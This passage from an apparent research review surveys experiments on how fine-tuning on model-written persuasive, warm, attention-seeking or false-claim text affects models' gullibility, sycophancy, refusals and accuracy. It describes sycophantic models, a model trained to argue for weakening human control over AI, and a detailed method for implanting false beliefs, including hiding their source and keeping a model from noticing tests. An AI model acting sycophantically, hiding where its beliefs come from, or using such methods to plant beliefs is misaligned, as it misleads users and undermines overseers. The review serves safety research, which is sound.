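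The model may also have kept arguing for the cause when it became a holder and received fundraising messages, and so persuaded itself to give. During training, the assistant had always argued for the donation or the healthier habit. The rise in words of compliance fits this account, because the list includes "help", "donate", "worthy" and "compassion", which are common in charity appeals. This would also explain how a corpus without replies to appeals could change the model's own replies so much. If training on appeals alone has little effect on resistance, as the third hypothesis predicts, then the model must have learned a response from the corpus, namely to promote giving. One could test this by asking the tuned model to defend a correct answer in chemistry. If it gave way there too, the damage would go beyond attitudes to donating.

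Cao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model can still make a distinction it no longer acts on. They examined models whose refusals had weakened, using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They fitted the probe to each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

The probe worked almost perfectly on activity at the last token of the request in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins. At that point, activity for harmful requests had moved closer to activity for harmless ones in the models with weakened refusals. The gap between the two, measured with a form of $d'$, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in those models, compared with 87% in the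 others.

A similar process could explain the generous Qwen model, but nobody has tested this with persuasion. Whether a fundraiser's story deserves belief is also harder to judge than whether a request is harmful. And a probe shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. The equivalent experiment would train a probe to tell sound appeals from unsound ones before persuasion training, then apply it afterwards.

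*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) reports an earlier tournament of the same game, with eight models and 280 matches. Holders that asked for verification tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38), while those that explicitly refused tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). The scoring may explain part of the advantage of asking for verification, because a reply such as "if you can prove it, I'll give $20" counts as giving nothing. Explicit refusals might also be more common in matches where the pressure is greater.

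This finding seems to conflict with the later tournament, where refusing on the first turn was associated with smaller losses. Most of the conflict comes from how "refusal" is defined. Sadab and colleagues report that the tuned Qwen model refused in 29% of its openings and gave something in the other 71%, so their "refusal" apparently covers any reply that commits no money, including a question about the charity's registration. The first-turn test therefore helps predict losses, but it can't distinguish a holder that checks claims from one that rejects everything.

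### Training a model to hold on to its money

In the reverse experiment, the same researchers taught a small model to resist persuasion. They collected 842 replies from two holders, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4, in games where the requester got nothing. They then trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce the complete replies, including the private reasoning. Before the training, Qwen3-4B gave away everything in 92% of its games and lost 94.8% of its money overall. After the training, it lost 1.0% of its money overall.

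This comparison isolates the effect of training on model-written text much better than the one for Qwen3-8B. Both versions were the same compressed model on the same hardware, with the extra parameters from training switched on or off. They played 48 matched games, and the trained version did better in every one. The source of the training text is also known, since other models wrote all of it. Training on a small amount of model-written text can therefore make a model harder to persuade, at least in this game, if the text consists of examples of successful resistance.

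However, the test was close to the training data. It used the same prompts and only two requesters, both versions of the same 4B model. One of them had been trained on messages by two DeepSeek models, and 16% of the student's training replies were answers to those DeepSeek models. The experiment used one student and one training run. It is also limited because every request in the game should be refused. Balanced training avoids this weakness by including messages that a model should accept.

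### Studies that measured persuasion only

In *Emergent Persuasion*, researchers tested whether a model trained on harmless arguments would start persuading people without being told to. They took 1,294 arguments about 56 claims from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2024 and removed 280 that were deliberately deceptive. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, with each claim as the user's message and an argument as the assistant's reply.

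The test used 600 other claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and another model judged whether the reply tried to win the user over. After tuning, the share of replies that did so rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories, from 25% to 33% on claims in favour of weakening human control over AI, and from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims. It barely changed on controversial topics. The test counts only arguments for the stated claim, so it misses cases where the tuned model argued against a conspiracy theory. The results also come from only one model and one training run.

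*Emergent Persuasion* doesn't report how many of the remaining 1,014 arguments a model wrote. Dalmiere and colleagues describe the dataset as coming from research that compared Claude's arguments with human ones, so it probably contains both. The same experimenters also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious replies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in the role of an evil assistant. The rate of attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics then rose from 0% to 82%. The malice of the replies is a more obvious cause of this rise than the fact that a model wrote them.

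The simulated user rightly doubted the conspiracy theories. The original model usually agreed with the user, while the tuned model more often argued back. These results don't suggest that the tuned model had become gullible. If anything, they suggest that training made it less ready to agree with a user whose view was sound. That would be poor judgment, but the opposite of what happened in the negotiation game. This is weak evidence about how the model responds to persuasion, though, because the user offered an opinion and didn't press it.

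Dalmiere and colleagues showed 835 Americans short texts about ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and measured how far each person's position moved. Different groups read texts written by one model at different stages of its training, texts written by GPT-4, or neutral texts. After training on conspiracy websites, the model moved opinions by an average of 0.103 on the study's scale. Further fine-tuning on Anthropic's arguments raised this to 0.178, a modest effect (0.30 standard deviations). Preference optimisation, using pairs from the same dataset, raised it to 0.185, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.178. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral texts, which is surprising given how persuasive models have been in larger experiments.

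We can't tell from this experiment whether persuasion training makes a model refuse less, because the model had largely stopped refusing before that training began. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse less. It still refused the instruction to make texts more persuasive, but it stopped refusing after it was trained on the conspiracy websites, which happened before the persuasion training. The websites came from an existing collection of web pages and weren't written by a model for this purpose, which is another sign that a loss of refusals doesn't depend on model-written text.

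In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by far the largest of these studies, 76,977 British participants discussed political issues with a model. The researchers tried two methods of persuasion training on open models, and only one made the models both more persuasive and less accurate.

The method that worked used a second model to choose replies for the model that talks to people. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the talking model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the GPT-4o copy chose the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, added about one checkable claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Because the procedure didn't change the talking model's parameters, it can't have made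 that model easier or harder to persuade.

The other method was ordinary fine-tuning on 9,270 conversations in which a model had shifted someone's opinion more than expected. Persuasion rose by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points. The conversations came from larger or more persuasive models, and the smaller Llama may have picked up their accuracy along with their style, though the study didn't test this.

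Models wrote the persuader's side of every conversation in this dataset, and it is the clearest large example of fine-tuning on model-written persuasive text in these experiments. The resulting Llama models would have been good ones to test for resistance to persuasion, but the researchers measured only their effect on people.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make even small models significantly better at changing beliefs in simulated settings. This result, too, is about how well models persuade.

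### Whether good persuaders resist better

Skill at persuading and skill at resisting had a correlation of only 0.14 in the negotiation tournament, so how well the trained models in these studies persuade is not good evidence of how easily they give in. Claude Opus 4.6, which drew larger donations than professional canvassers in the experiment described earlier, was one of the stronger requesters but lost more as a holder than most of the large models. Grok 4.1 Fast was a below-average requester but lost nothing as a holder.

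The evidence for independence is weak. With fifteen agents, a standard 95% interval around the correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.40 to 0.61, so the true relation could be fairly strong in either direction. Sakhawat and Sadab found a correlation of 0.33 among their eight models, and the same calculation gives an interval from about −0.49 to 0.84. The two tournaments also share a game, an author and several models, so their estimates aren't fully separate.

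In contrast, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, found that among small models the best persuaders were also the easiest to persuade. The models played characters with different backgrounds and answered questions about propagandistic statements before and after reading an argument. The thesis measured how far the distribution of answers moved in any direction, so a model that answered erratically could look highly persuadable. The results may differ because of the measure, the size of the models or the task. Roy's characters had no instructions to protect anything, unlike the holder in the game.

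A correlation across finished models also can't predict how training will change one of them. Two abilities can be uncorrelated across models, yet training could still change both in a single model. Testing for this requires comparing the same model in both roles before and after training. Sadab and colleagues report this comparison only for Qwen3-8B, and technical failures spoiled half of the games it played as requester before training.

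They came close to a better test with Qwen3-4B. Besides teaching one copy to resist, they trained another on 595 persuasive messages that two DeepSeek models had written in games where they raised money. This second copy became a stronger persuader, and the share it raised from two other small models increased from 43.6% to 68.0%. The researchers ran the untrained version on the same hardware, but they report no games in which the newly trained persuader held the money. Such games would have revealed little anyway, because the untrained model already gave away almost everything it had. The experiment would need to start with a model that resists well enough for a drop in resistance to be measurable.

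## Experiments that train a model on warm or attention-seeking text

The dialogues used to train Qwen3-8B contained arguments, requests and added empathy, so that experiment can't show whether a change of tone alone would have made the model more generous. Two other groups mainly changed the style of the training text. One used chatbot replies that a model had rewritten to sound warmer, and the other used social media posts that attract attention.

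### Training on warm replies

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in the voice of a close and supportive friend. They told it to add reassurance, acknowledge the user's feelings and keep every fact. They checked a sample of 50 rewrites, then fine-tuned five models on the full set: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

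The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models say the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might reply that coughing sometimes provides relief.

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. Warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the original models' when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points higher when users expressed sadness. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which seems to conflict with these figures. The results for each model, listed in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less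 reliable* (2025), explain most of the difference. The table shows how many points each model's error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
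| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The researchers also tried other contexts, including anger, happiness and high stakes. Across all of them, only about a third of the combinations of model and context show a rise of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those come from Mistral Small and Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worst cases. (The averages in the table differ slightly from the headline figures, which come from a statistical model that adjusts for model and task. The 11-point figure also pools all the contexts in which users stated a false belief.)

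The 11-point figure overstates how much resistance the models lost, because the warm models already made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. A better measure is how much accuracy a model loses when the user adds a wrong answer to the same question. On plain questions, the original models lost 4.9 points on average and the warm models 6.7, or 6% and 9% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. When the user was also sad, the original models lost 5.0 points and the warm models 8.3. Warmth training reduced resistance by only a few points on average, and on plain questions Llama 70B and Mistral Small lost slightly less accuracy than before training.

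Even this measure mixes two causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may change its answer because a claim moves it further or because it held the answer less firmly. It finds that post-training changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how far a claim moves it. If warmth training made the models hold their answers less firmly, a wrong suggestion would change more answers even if it was no more persuasive than before.

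The results on sadness are more relevant to emotional appeals. Adding a sad remark to a question lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points in the original models and 5.2 points in the warm models, although the remark gave no reason to change the answer. So learning to write warm replies can make a model more sensitive to emotion in the messages it reads. This didn't happen in the warm versions of GPT-4o and Mistral Small, which were more accurate on questions with a sad remark than on plain questions.

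### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's general ability, whatever tone it trains. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A general loss of ability might explain some of Llama 8B's errors, but probably not the larger models' errors.

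The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general drop in refusals doesn't explain the errors either. But the two Llama models apparently became much less likely to decline medical questions. In the 2025 version, the original models answered those questions with phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI" 708 times (8B) and 633 times (70B). After warmth training, the counts were 56 and 50. The other three models showed no such drop. The researchers excluded replies with these phrases when they counted errors, so the Llama comparisons don't cover exactly the same questions before and after training.

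Differences in reply length explain little of the average effect, which falls from 7.43 points to 6.99 after adjusting for length. The warm replies were shorter (734 characters versus 877), and longer replies were slightly more accurate.

The most informative control trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies in a cold style, meaning concise, direct and unemotional. Depending on the model and context, the error rate ranged from 3 points above the original model's to 13 points below it. GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold replies, so the difference in error rates between the warm and cold models must come from something about the warm style, rather than from the choice of conversations or the fact that a model wrote the replies. Emotion may not be the only cause, because the cold replies were also more direct, and a model that learns to be direct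 may contradict users more readily.

Users stated only wrong beliefs in these tests, so the cold models' better scores don't show that they were better at judging when to agree. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy, but it also made seven of the eight more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. The instruction seems to have made the models more reluctant to agree rather than better at judging when to agree.

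In the last control, Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm without training them. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 70B, so a warm style can reduce accuracy without any fine-tuning. However, the average effect was smaller and less consistent, and Llama 70B answered plain questions more accurately with the instruction than without it. Role-play results are also mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters with different personalities. The more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the models, but less sycophantic in GPT-OSS 20B.

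### A re-test with unedited replies

The Oxford study did not train any model on ChatGPT's original replies, so it had no control showing the effect of training on the conversations without a change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on it. One version of the dataset kept the original replies, another made all of them warm, and a third matched the tone to the subject, for example firm with mistaken users and warm with distressed ones.

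Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. The average drop was 6.3 points for the original replies and 5.9 for the warm replies on the trivia, misconception and medical tests, which both studies used in some form. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

The re-test is a serious challenge to the Oxford result, but it may apply mainly to small models. In the Oxford study, only the smallest model showed general damage. Cold training on the same conversations did little harm to the larger models, which would be surprising if the conversations themselves were the problem. Unlike the Oxford study, the re-test used multiple choice for the medical and misconception questions, which leaves a model no room to soften a correction or reassure the user.

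Its test of sycophancy could hardly have detected a loss of resistance. The models read a profile of a user with a stated opinion, then chose an answer to a question about philosophy, politics or language research. Before training, they already chose the user's answer 94% to 96% of the time. Many of these questions also have no agreed right answer.

A test of honesty under pressure is more useful. It checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when the prompt pushes it to, for example by asking for an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax. In all three model families, the warm models were less honest than the models with a matched tone. They were also less honest when the researchers repeated the comparison with 4,803 examples closer to the tests. However, in the larger dataset the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies. The test has only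 125 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that warmth does less harm when the training examples also show when to be firm.

Running the same control on the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, with free-text answers and false user beliefs, would settle much of the dispute. For now, the evidence that warmth lowers accuracy is stronger for those larger models than for small ones.

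### Writing warmly and reading emotional messages

Both studies trained the model to write warm replies and left the users' messages unchanged. The Oxford study is therefore strong evidence about what can happen when a model learns to write in an emotional style. It is most relevant to the fundraising developer if the new model learns to write the appeals itself.

Warm replies are still an imperfect match for fundraising appeals. An appeal asks its reader for something, while a warm reply responds to someone, and GPT-4o was instructed to validate that person's feelings. The models were trained on thousands of replies that accommodated users, so they may have learned a way of responding as well as a tone. This is consistent with the hypothesis that the responses in the training examples determine the effect on resistance to persuasion, but it doesn't show what effect training on appeals without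 responses would have.

Ordinary fine-tuning data can teach the same habit without anyone choosing a warm style. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that accompanies sycophancy, then measured how strongly training examples matched it. By this measure, fine-tuning and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example. Developers who worry only about preference optimisation could therefore miss sycophancy in fine-tuning data, although the measure doesn't show what a model learns from that data.

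The evidence is much weaker for emotional text that a model only reads, such as a masked user message. Neither warmth study isolated the effect of emotional user messages in the training data. About a sixth of the re-test's 4,803 examples came from mental-health counselling, but both versions of the dataset included them, so their effect can't be separated from that of the rest. Researchers in both studies added emotional remarks to users' messages only in the tests, and the results were mixed. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions for two original models and four fine-tuned ones. Honesty under pressure rose in all six, by 5 to 24 points, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering the medical question. Emotion in a message can evidently make a model more cautious as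 well as less accurate.

### Training on popular and sensationalist posts

Continued pretraining is closer to the case where appeals enter the training data as plain documents. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used this method with public Twitter/X posts and defined junk posts in two ways.

*Engaging* junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. *Sensationalist* junk posts were those that GPT-4o-mini classified as superficial or attention-seeking, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. The control posts for this group were ones it rated as high quality. Its ratings agreed with human judgements 76% of the time.

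The researchers trained four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on either junk or control posts. In the engaging version, each set of posts had about 1.2 million tokens. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning on 5,000 examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, including a version trained on no posts.

| Llama 3 8B | No posts | Engaging: control | Engaging: junk | Sensationalist: control | Sensationalist: junk |
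|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

The proportion of junk made a large difference. With engaging junk, the score on science questions fell from 72.1 with no junk to 69.3 when half the posts were junk, and to 64.1 when 80% were. With sensationalist junk, a mixture of 80% junk did not lower this score. Developers would rarely train a model only on such text, so the results for pure junk are extreme cases.

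Most of the wrong answers on science questions came from models that skipped some or all of their reasoning. After training on engaging junk, models gave no reasoning before the answer in 84% of failures. This may partly reflect the length of the posts, so the researchers also tested length and popularity separately. Training on short posts lowered the score by 10.0 points compared with long ones, and popular posts lowered it by 16.6 compared with unpopular ones. For harmful requests, length had the larger effect, raising the risk score by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity.

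None of these tests pressed a model to give up a correct answer, so the study doesn't directly measure resistance to persuasion. The test with harmful requests comes closest to doing so. The sensationalist posts, which resemble persuasive text more than the other kind of junk does, raised the risk score by only 0.6 points more than their control posts, which raised it by 22.4 points. Xing and colleagues connect this with a finding by Qi and colleagues (2023) that even harmless fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Junk text could still affect persuasion indirectly. In the legal experiments described earlier, models with more room to reason were slightly harder to persuade, so a model that has learned to skip its reasoning might give in more easily.

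The study also doesn't test whether machine authorship matters, because the researchers selected posts by length, popularity and style without identifying who or what had written them. An anonymous version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, was under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, but there appears to be no accepted version, and no independent replication is known.

The Oxford study measured how models respond to false beliefs and emotion, but trained them only on replies. Xing and colleagues trained models on whole documents and varied the dose, but did not measure resistance to persuasion. A useful next experiment would train models on different doses of model-written appeals, formatted as plain documents, and then test them on the Oxford study's questions, using both correct and incorrect user beliefs.

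### Repair and screening

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair Llama after training it on engaging junk text. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it skipped less reasoning but made even more mistakes. Criticism from the stronger GPT-4o-mini worked better. After six rounds, the model's rate of skipped reasoning was about as low as the original's, though the critic also supplied some of the knowledge and logic.

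Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best repaired models were still worse than the original by 17.3 points on science questions (down from about 20 before the repair), 9 points on long texts (down from about 23) and 17.4 points on the risk score (down from about 27). The repair data was general and did not target the skipped reasoning, so examples that demonstrate careful reasoning might work better.

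The researchers propose screening posts by social engagement before continued pretraining. Popularity was only weakly related to length and quality ratings, so a quality filter could miss popular posts that harm reasoning. The screening would require little new data collection because platforms already record likes and replies.

The method would not help with newly generated fundraising appeals, because they have no likes to count. The closest equivalent would be a score for how much each appeal persuades its readers. But a high score may not mean an appeal is harmful to train on. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, fine-tuning on unusually persuasive conversations made a model's claims more accurate.

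## Experiments that train a model on documents asserting a false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes the content of the training text, whereas the experiments with warm replies and attention-seeking posts mainly changed its style. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that treat a chosen false claim as true, then train another model on them. Safety researchers use the method to give a model a false picture of its situation, for example so that it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

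Most of these documents state the claim as settled fact without arguing for it, so they only partly resemble persuasive text. But a model wrote them, they can be emphatic, and they often change what the trained model accepts as true. "Accepts" and "believes" here mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true.

### How the method works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (October 2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

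The researchers begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. In the cake version, bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The reasons and consequences in this background keep the later documents consistent. A model then lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises each one once. That revision strengthened the trained model's belief, while a second round left it unchanged or slightly weaker.

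The full set has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 per claim to write. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these steps, the trained model tends to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. They then train the model to predict every token except the tag, so this is the plain-document route from the donor example.

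Models usually began to treat a claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents that asserted it. The fundraising developer's several thousand appeals could therefore be enough to implant a claim that they all repeat, such as that a certain charity is legitimate. Appeals for many different causes would repeat any one claim far less often.

The model absorbed the claim less well when the researchers replaced the documents with conversations and trained it to predict only the assistant's messages. Training it to predict both sides of the conversation worked about as well as training on documents.

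The claims varied in how badly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False account of an event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
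| False account of a later event | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The researchers put the cake claim in the first group. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests.

### How deeply the models absorbed the claims

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the models used a claim in tasks that never mentioned it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimate how much bakeries spend maintaining equipment. Models trained on the documents often used the implanted claims in such tasks. The original model also did so when a carefully written prompt stated that a claim was true, but it often dropped the claim under pressure.

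The trained models' beliefs were harder to change. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense lowered their belief in the false claim only slightly. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B in the same way and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F is commonly recommended but still chose 450°F.

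The third set of tests used probes, the simple classifiers of internal activity described earlier. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most implausible claims. A stricter search could still separate most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but it failed on all five claims about later events and three of the five about earlier ones.

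None of this guarantees that a model has adopted a claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may accept the claim in some contexts and not others. Slocum and colleagues checked for role-play by telling an untrained model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on simple questions but often abandoned the claim when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also abandoned the claim more readily than the trained models when a false answer would have caused harm, at least for technical claims and claims about earlier events. Simple role-play therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but dependence on context is still a problem. The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

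### Finding errors and recognising synthetic text

The gravity model was an exception. When the researchers showed trained models a text that repeated the implanted claim and asked what was false in it, the models usually missed the error unless the claim was among the least plausible.

In the Kansas example, the researchers told the model that another model with some false beliefs had written the text. The trained model made a confused objection to a detail about a six-week abortion ban, then repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed, when voters had rejected it. The original model, given the same false claim in its prompt, found the error at once.

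This looks like a loss of scepticism, but every text contained the false claim, so the results can't show whether the models had become worse at distinguishing true texts from false ones or just less likely to object. Also, for events after the training data ends, even the original model often lacked the knowledge to find the error.

The researchers also asked models to rate how realistic 40 of the training documents looked. The original Llama rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning label. After training, each model rated the documents on its own topic as more realistic. Models trained on some plausible claims, including the one about Kansas, rated those documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

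Belief in the claim might explain the higher ratings, since a document looks less fake to a reader who accepts what it says. But the model had also just trained on documents in that style, so familiarity could have the same effect. If the cake model also rated the gravity documents as more realistic, the cause would probably be familiarity with the style, but the published ratings cover only each model's own topic.

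The original model's ratings show that Llama could recognise the documents as synthetic, yet it absorbed their claims when trained on them. This is another reason to doubt that scepticism protects a model in training. The researchers then labelled every document as a synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false, and in another version listed the false parts. When asked, models easily recognised from these labels that the documents were false, but in training, the labels weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

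Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that models also came to believe a false claim when fine-tuned on documents that flagged it as false. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study, the effect persisted when the documents were presented as fiction or came from a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner of a race, helped more, but the models still expressed the false belief 39.9% of the time on average across six claims.

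These results make sense because the model is trained to predict text accurately whether or not the text is true, so nothing in training requires it to use its ability to spot a fake. Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that did block the false belief. They trained a model on conversations in which a prompt listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The same instruction worked less well with documents.

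Citing credible sources made little difference to how well the documents implanted false claims. Earlier work had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources more, so the researchers had Claude rewrite the documents in three versions: one naming well-known people and institutions, one naming believable invented ones, and one with no names or signs of authority. All three worked about equally well. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Consistency and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more than realism. A model may therefore not discount a claim in its training data just because the source is dubious.

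### Resistance to correction

Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each trained model's false claim for up to four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models usually kept the claim, and often tried to change Claude's mind. If the training had simply made them easy to persuade, they should have yielded to Claude's arguments.

The same training can therefore make a model less critical of a claim and more resistant to correction. The cake model was defending an error, so its firmness doesn't count as resistance to persuasion, though a researcher who measured only how often it changed its answer would conclude that it had become harder to persuade. An assistant trained on documents that describe a fraudulent charity as legitimate might likewise dismiss a donor's well-founded warnings about it.

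However, some of Claude's arguments were weak. In the Kansas debate, Claude repeatedly argued that a 52–48 vote was too narrow to have immediate legal consequences. A narrow win can still change the law, so this was not a contradiction in the claim. The trained model answered with details from its training documents about turnout in rural counties. The model that knew the claim only from its prompt eventually conceded that its account was "problematic", although it had little reason to. On this argument alone, the trained model's reply was more reasonable, even though its conclusion was false.

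Better evidence had more effect, and the trained models' belief in the false claim fell substantially when the researchers simulated a web search that returned a detailed true account. This may not reflect good judgement, because a simulated search that returned the false account moved the original model about as strongly toward the false claim. Both the trained and original models seem to give great weight to search results, whether or not the results are true.

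### False claims supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as true. Each training example began with a one-sentence claim, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. The researchers masked the claim so that the model was trained to predict only the document. The training data also included true claims and ordinary conversations.

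In the donor example's terms, the model reads a message and learns a response that accepts it. It also came to accept claims that were not in its training data. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B treated new false claims as true 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. This supports the hypothesis that responses in the training data determine how a model reacts to persuasion. It also shows that a model can learn to accept a category of messages, although the marked part of the prompt may work more like an instruction than an argument.

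Training one model on several false claims at once produced weaker beliefs than training a separate model on each claim. In one test, a user asked about a claim, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally told the model to correct itself. The model trained on several claims still endorsed the false claim in 47% of conversations. The original model did so in 0.6%, partly because a conversation counted only if the model had also endorsed the claim at the start. Models trained separately on each claim kept endorsing it more often. They were also more likely to stay consistent with the false claim when a question assumed the true fact, which required contradicting the user.

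A further stage of reinforcement learning penalised the model for saying that the claim came from its prompt. The share that held out rose to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this stage might teach a model to hide the source without believing the claim any more firmly. Larger models may also be harder to convince this way. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

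The contrast with the debates suggests that a false claim is easier to correct when it appears in a model's prompt than when the model has trained on thousands of documents about it. The fundraising developer may therefore find it harder to correct claims repeated throughout the training data than the same claims in a single incoming appeal.

### One false belief or a general loss of scepticism?

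*Believe It or Not* shows that training can make a model accept a particular claim, but it doesn't show a general loss of scepticism. The cake model learned that cakes bake at 450°F, so a text that says so no longer conflicts with what it has learned. It could fail to object to that text and still be just as good at finding mistakes about bridges or tax law. The model also held to the claim in debate, which fits this explanation because a generally gullible model should have been easy to talk out of it.

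Other evidence mostly supports the same reading. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used probes to track the beliefs of Llama 3 8B and found that control beliefs stayed largely stable after the training. Sutradhar and Roger took a readout of Qwen3-8B's internal activity as it read a claim, and counted how many of the ten strongest words at each point expressed falsity, such as "false" and "wrong". The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims. Models trained on a single claim averaged 0.006 for that claim and 0.324 for false claims that other models had been trained on.

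These models clearly no longer registered the claim they were trained on as false, but they still reacted to other falsehoods. That reaction was about 39% weaker than in the original model, which suggests some wider effect.

Another test by Sutradhar and Roger gives stronger evidence of a wider effect. They asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as the "Casparian Prize" and the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The table shows the average probability each model gave to "real".

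| Model | Real things | Invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94.6% | 0.8% |
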